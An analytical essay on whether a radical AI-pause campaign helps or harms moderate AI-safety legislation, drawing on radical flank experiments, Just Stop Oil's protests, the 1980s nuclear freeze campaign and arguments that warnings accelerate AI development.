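The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's most demanding members bring to its moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in 1984. He found that white donors gave more money to moderate civil rights organizations as more radical Black organizations emerged, although many people had expected a backlash. Cause and effect are hard to separate in a case like this, because radicals may turn to extreme methods when they see moderates gaining ground.

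*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided that problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The first group's aims and tactics varied separately. In the animal rights experiment, it wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all human use of animal products. Its members either held peaceful marches or else blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. The second experiment used climate groups.

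The table shows average support for the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| What people had read about the other group | Moderate animal rights group | Moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

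Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments by about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Radical aims had no statistically significant effect on that support in either experiment. PauseAI combines a radical aim with lawful protest, so it belongs in the second row. Support for the moderates was slightly higher there than in the first row, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

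In the animal rights experiment, radical aims reduced support for the group that held them from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger drop than radical tactics caused. A campaign like PauseAI's could therefore make itself unpopular without helping anyone else much.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their method favors a positive result, because people who read about two groups minutes apart are likely to compare them. In politics, voters may hear about two groups months apart, and opponents work hard to convince them that the groups are the same.

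*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reported six experiments in which extreme protest, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, reduced support for the movement that used it. In five of them it also reduced support for the movement's cause. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2022 experiments, which instead measured the effect on a separate moderate group, so both sets of findings can be true.

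Later results are mixed but mostly compatible with this. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain in which extreme tactics hurt the protesters' image but did not reduce support for the wider climate movement. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) found that a radical flank increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but its only effect in an American experiment with 455 was to reduce support for the radicals.

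Researchers looked for the effect outside the laboratory in Britain, where the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had the polling company YouGov question the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the research in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

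The blockade probably explains only part of that rise. For each point that a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil rose on the survey's scale, their support for Friends of the Earth rose by an average of 0.09 points. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, which accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point gain in support. The UN climate summit began during the same fortnight and may explain the rest. People who learned more about Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies.

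### From surveys to laws

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, asked whether the protests affected policy. That is closer to what an AI campaigner needs to know than whether Friends of the Earth became slightly more popular, which doesn't by itself change the law.

Just Stop Oil wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. British newspapers published 106 articles mentioning oil and gas licenses in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, after coverage of the protests surged. But in a small survey that July, only 17 of 250 people could describe the group's demand reasonably accurately. Conservative ministers, who wanted to issue more licenses, called the opposition Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil". Opinion moved against a ban on new licenses over that summer, mainly among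 Conservative voters, but had moved back by February 2025.

The group ended its disruptive protests in 2025 and claimed victory because a ban on new licenses had become government policy. Berglund and colleagues think the group made the issue more prominent, but say it is impossible to know whether any party would have acted differently without it. Politicians also cited the group to justify harsher laws against protest.

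We can therefore learn little about legislation from the experiments. They measure people's attitudes to organizations shortly after reading about them, while a senator's vote depends on party leaders, donors and the voters who care most about the issue. Berglund and colleagues also cite research on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements suggesting that protest rarely changes policy unless the public and some politicians are already favorable. To see how a demand fares in Congress, we need a case that reached Congress.

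### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent is an American campaign of the early 1980s to halt the nuclear arms race. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg published a call for both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, a demand simple enough to put on a ballot. The historian Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that peace groups had until then been asking for a moratorium by the United States alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop.

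She planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and other large organizations, then the general public, and to enter electoral politics last. Local activists moved faster, putting the freeze on the ballot in 62 towns in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won in 59. In June 1982 the campaign drew 750,000 or more people to Central Park in New York. That fall, ten states voted on a freeze and nine approved it. Nukewatch, an antinuclear group, counts 10.7 million votes in favor out of about 18 million. In polls the following year, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze.

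The state votes bound nobody, because states don't make arms policy. In Congress, a freeze resolution lost in the House in August 1982 by two votes, according to the historians Hewitt and Lawson. A new House passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, after seven weeks of intermittent debate and many amendments. The resolution only urged the president to negotiate, and one amendment would have ended the freeze if the two countries failed to agree on reductions within a set period. Later that month the House approved money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a freeze in October.

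President Reagan fought the freeze campaign throughout. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that the White House had feared the campaign would hurt its weapons program in Congress and Reagan's chances in the 1984 election. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) describes how the White House also used abortion and school prayer to draw religious supporters away from the campaign. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and lost 49 states. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

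Yet Reagan changed what he said and what he offered. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In May he announced talks on reducing long-range weapons. According to his secretary of state's memoirs, in the fall of 1983 Reagan suggested proposing the abolition of all nuclear weapons "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue". In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, and by the early 1990s both countries had stopped nuclear testing and were cutting their arsenals.

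Wittner credits much of this to the freeze campaign and its allies abroad, partly because Gorbachev himself said that antiwar movements had shaped his thinking. Peterson replies that this gives the campaign too much credit. The American buildup continued, and the campaign had lost its force before Reagan's second term, when the treaties came. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons since at least 1945, when he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them. In November 1981, after large protests in Europe but before the freeze became a national issue, he offered to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own.

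People can call the campaign futile or effective without disagreeing about any of these events, because they can mean different things by success.

| Meaning of success | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A mutual freeze | The governments never negotiated one | Futile |
| Fewer new weapons | Congress held up money for the MX in December 1982 and approved it in 1983 | Mostly futile |
| A president more willing to negotiate | Reagan changed his language and announced talks in spring 1982 | Probably effective |
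| The later treaties | They went further than a freeze, but followed Gorbachev's rise and the campaign's decline | Disputed |

The best evidence of influence is Reagan's 1983 remark, because he gave public pressure as his reason. The delay to the MX missile is also impressive. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) claimed that no modern president had ever lost a vote on such an important weapon. It is much harder to show that the campaign produced the 1987 treaty, because the campaign had faded by 1985.

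Moderates could use the nuclear freeze movement to bargain with Reagan. In 1983 Democrats such as Les Aspin and Al Gore voted for the MX missile in return for a more flexible position in arms talks. Their bargaining helped arms control but hurt the freeze.

### Whether a pause has friendly moderates

Leicht argues that a radical flank helps moderates who want something similar by gentler means, and in March 2026 he could find no such moderates for an AI pause. Within hours of the data center moratorium's announcement, moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it in terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Senator Elissa Slotkin's recent AI proposal seemed to Leicht to address different problems. He thought a moderate who borrowed from the campaign would take the popular worry about jobs and leave out the risk of catastrophe.

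He also expected moderates to gain by condemning the pause, because a senator who attacks it can then propose AI rules without seeming hostile to technology.

Events have since weakened the claim that there are no friendly moderates. By the end of 2026, House Democrats and Republicans had jointly sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the American AI Security Act, each of which could delay or stop a dangerous model. All three are about catastrophic risk, not jobs. Amodei had also called for limits on the pace of development.

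The pause campaign may not have produced these allies. The announcement of Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei gave as one of his reasons, could have persuaded the same people even if nobody had proposed a pause. Records of how the sponsors chose their provisions would help settle the question, especially if they showed that a sponsor had promoted an emergency power to colleagues as an alternative to a ban.

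Leicht was partly right that moderates would condemn the pause. Amodei, for example, rejects a pause but asks for a milder slowdown. Such condemnation may help slow AI, though. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates who distance themselves from a radical flank could benefit more from the contrast. The condemnation Leicht fears would come from politicians who reject a pause and then do little about catastrophic risk. Votes on the three bills would show how common such politicians are, but Congress has not held any.

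Keeping their distance from a moratorium did not always help candidates with voters either, as Hinojosa's victory in Texas showed. But her supporters may have cared more about electricity prices than about AI risk, which fits Leicht's warning about what gets lost when a demand becomes popular.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether radical demands about AI change support for milder rules, and the climate results may not carry over. Twelve members of Just Stop Oil who spoke to a researcher for Waging Nonviolence (2023) generally regarded their demand as moderate and their tactics as radical, which is almost the reverse of PauseAI.

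Researchers could run a suitable experiment cheaply by randomly assigning people to read about a pause treaty, a blockade of an AI company's offices or an unrelated topic, and then asking everyone about compulsory audits. They would need roughly 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the climate experiment. Some participants could also read a senator's condemnation of the pause, which would test Leicht's claim directly.

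### Whether warnings speed up AI development

Campaigners might also make companies and governments build AI faster. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that this has already happened once, when people who feared superintelligence spread the belief that it was possible and enormously powerful, and so inspired others to try to build it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and helped found OpenAI months later.

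Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake with governments. If campaigners convince Washington that AI will decide humanity's future, he thinks Washington will take over the research for military purposes instead of stopping it. He also doubts that a delay would help, because American institutions have been getting less competent.

His history of the companies is persuasive about their origins, but it doesn't show how much faster AI developed as a result. Google and other large firms were already investing heavily in the same methods and had commercial reasons to continue. The history is also mostly about people who tried to make AI safe by funding AI laboratories, joining them or sending them recruits, rather than by asking anyone to stop. PauseAI's campaign might have a different effect, and it began after ChatGPT had shown the world how powerful AI could become.

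The nuclear freeze offers some support for his prediction about governments, because a demand to stop building weapons may have helped start a new military program. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a huge research program on missile defense, and Peterson treats the initiative as part of the White House's attack on the freeze.

But governments do sometimes give up a powerful technology. The United States developed biological weapons for more than 25 years before President Nixon ended the program in 1969. Trump's enthusiasm for superintelligence is weak evidence for Landau-Taylor's argument, because he calls the warnings a hoax and so was not persuaded by them. The politicians who took the warnings most seriously, such as Sanders and Casar, proposed a ban.

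Landau-Taylor's argument also applies to modest proposals, since even an advocate of audits has to tell Congress that AI could be catastrophic. How advocates describe the danger may matter more than how much they ask for. A government has a reason to race if it hears that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, but much less reason if it believes that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it.
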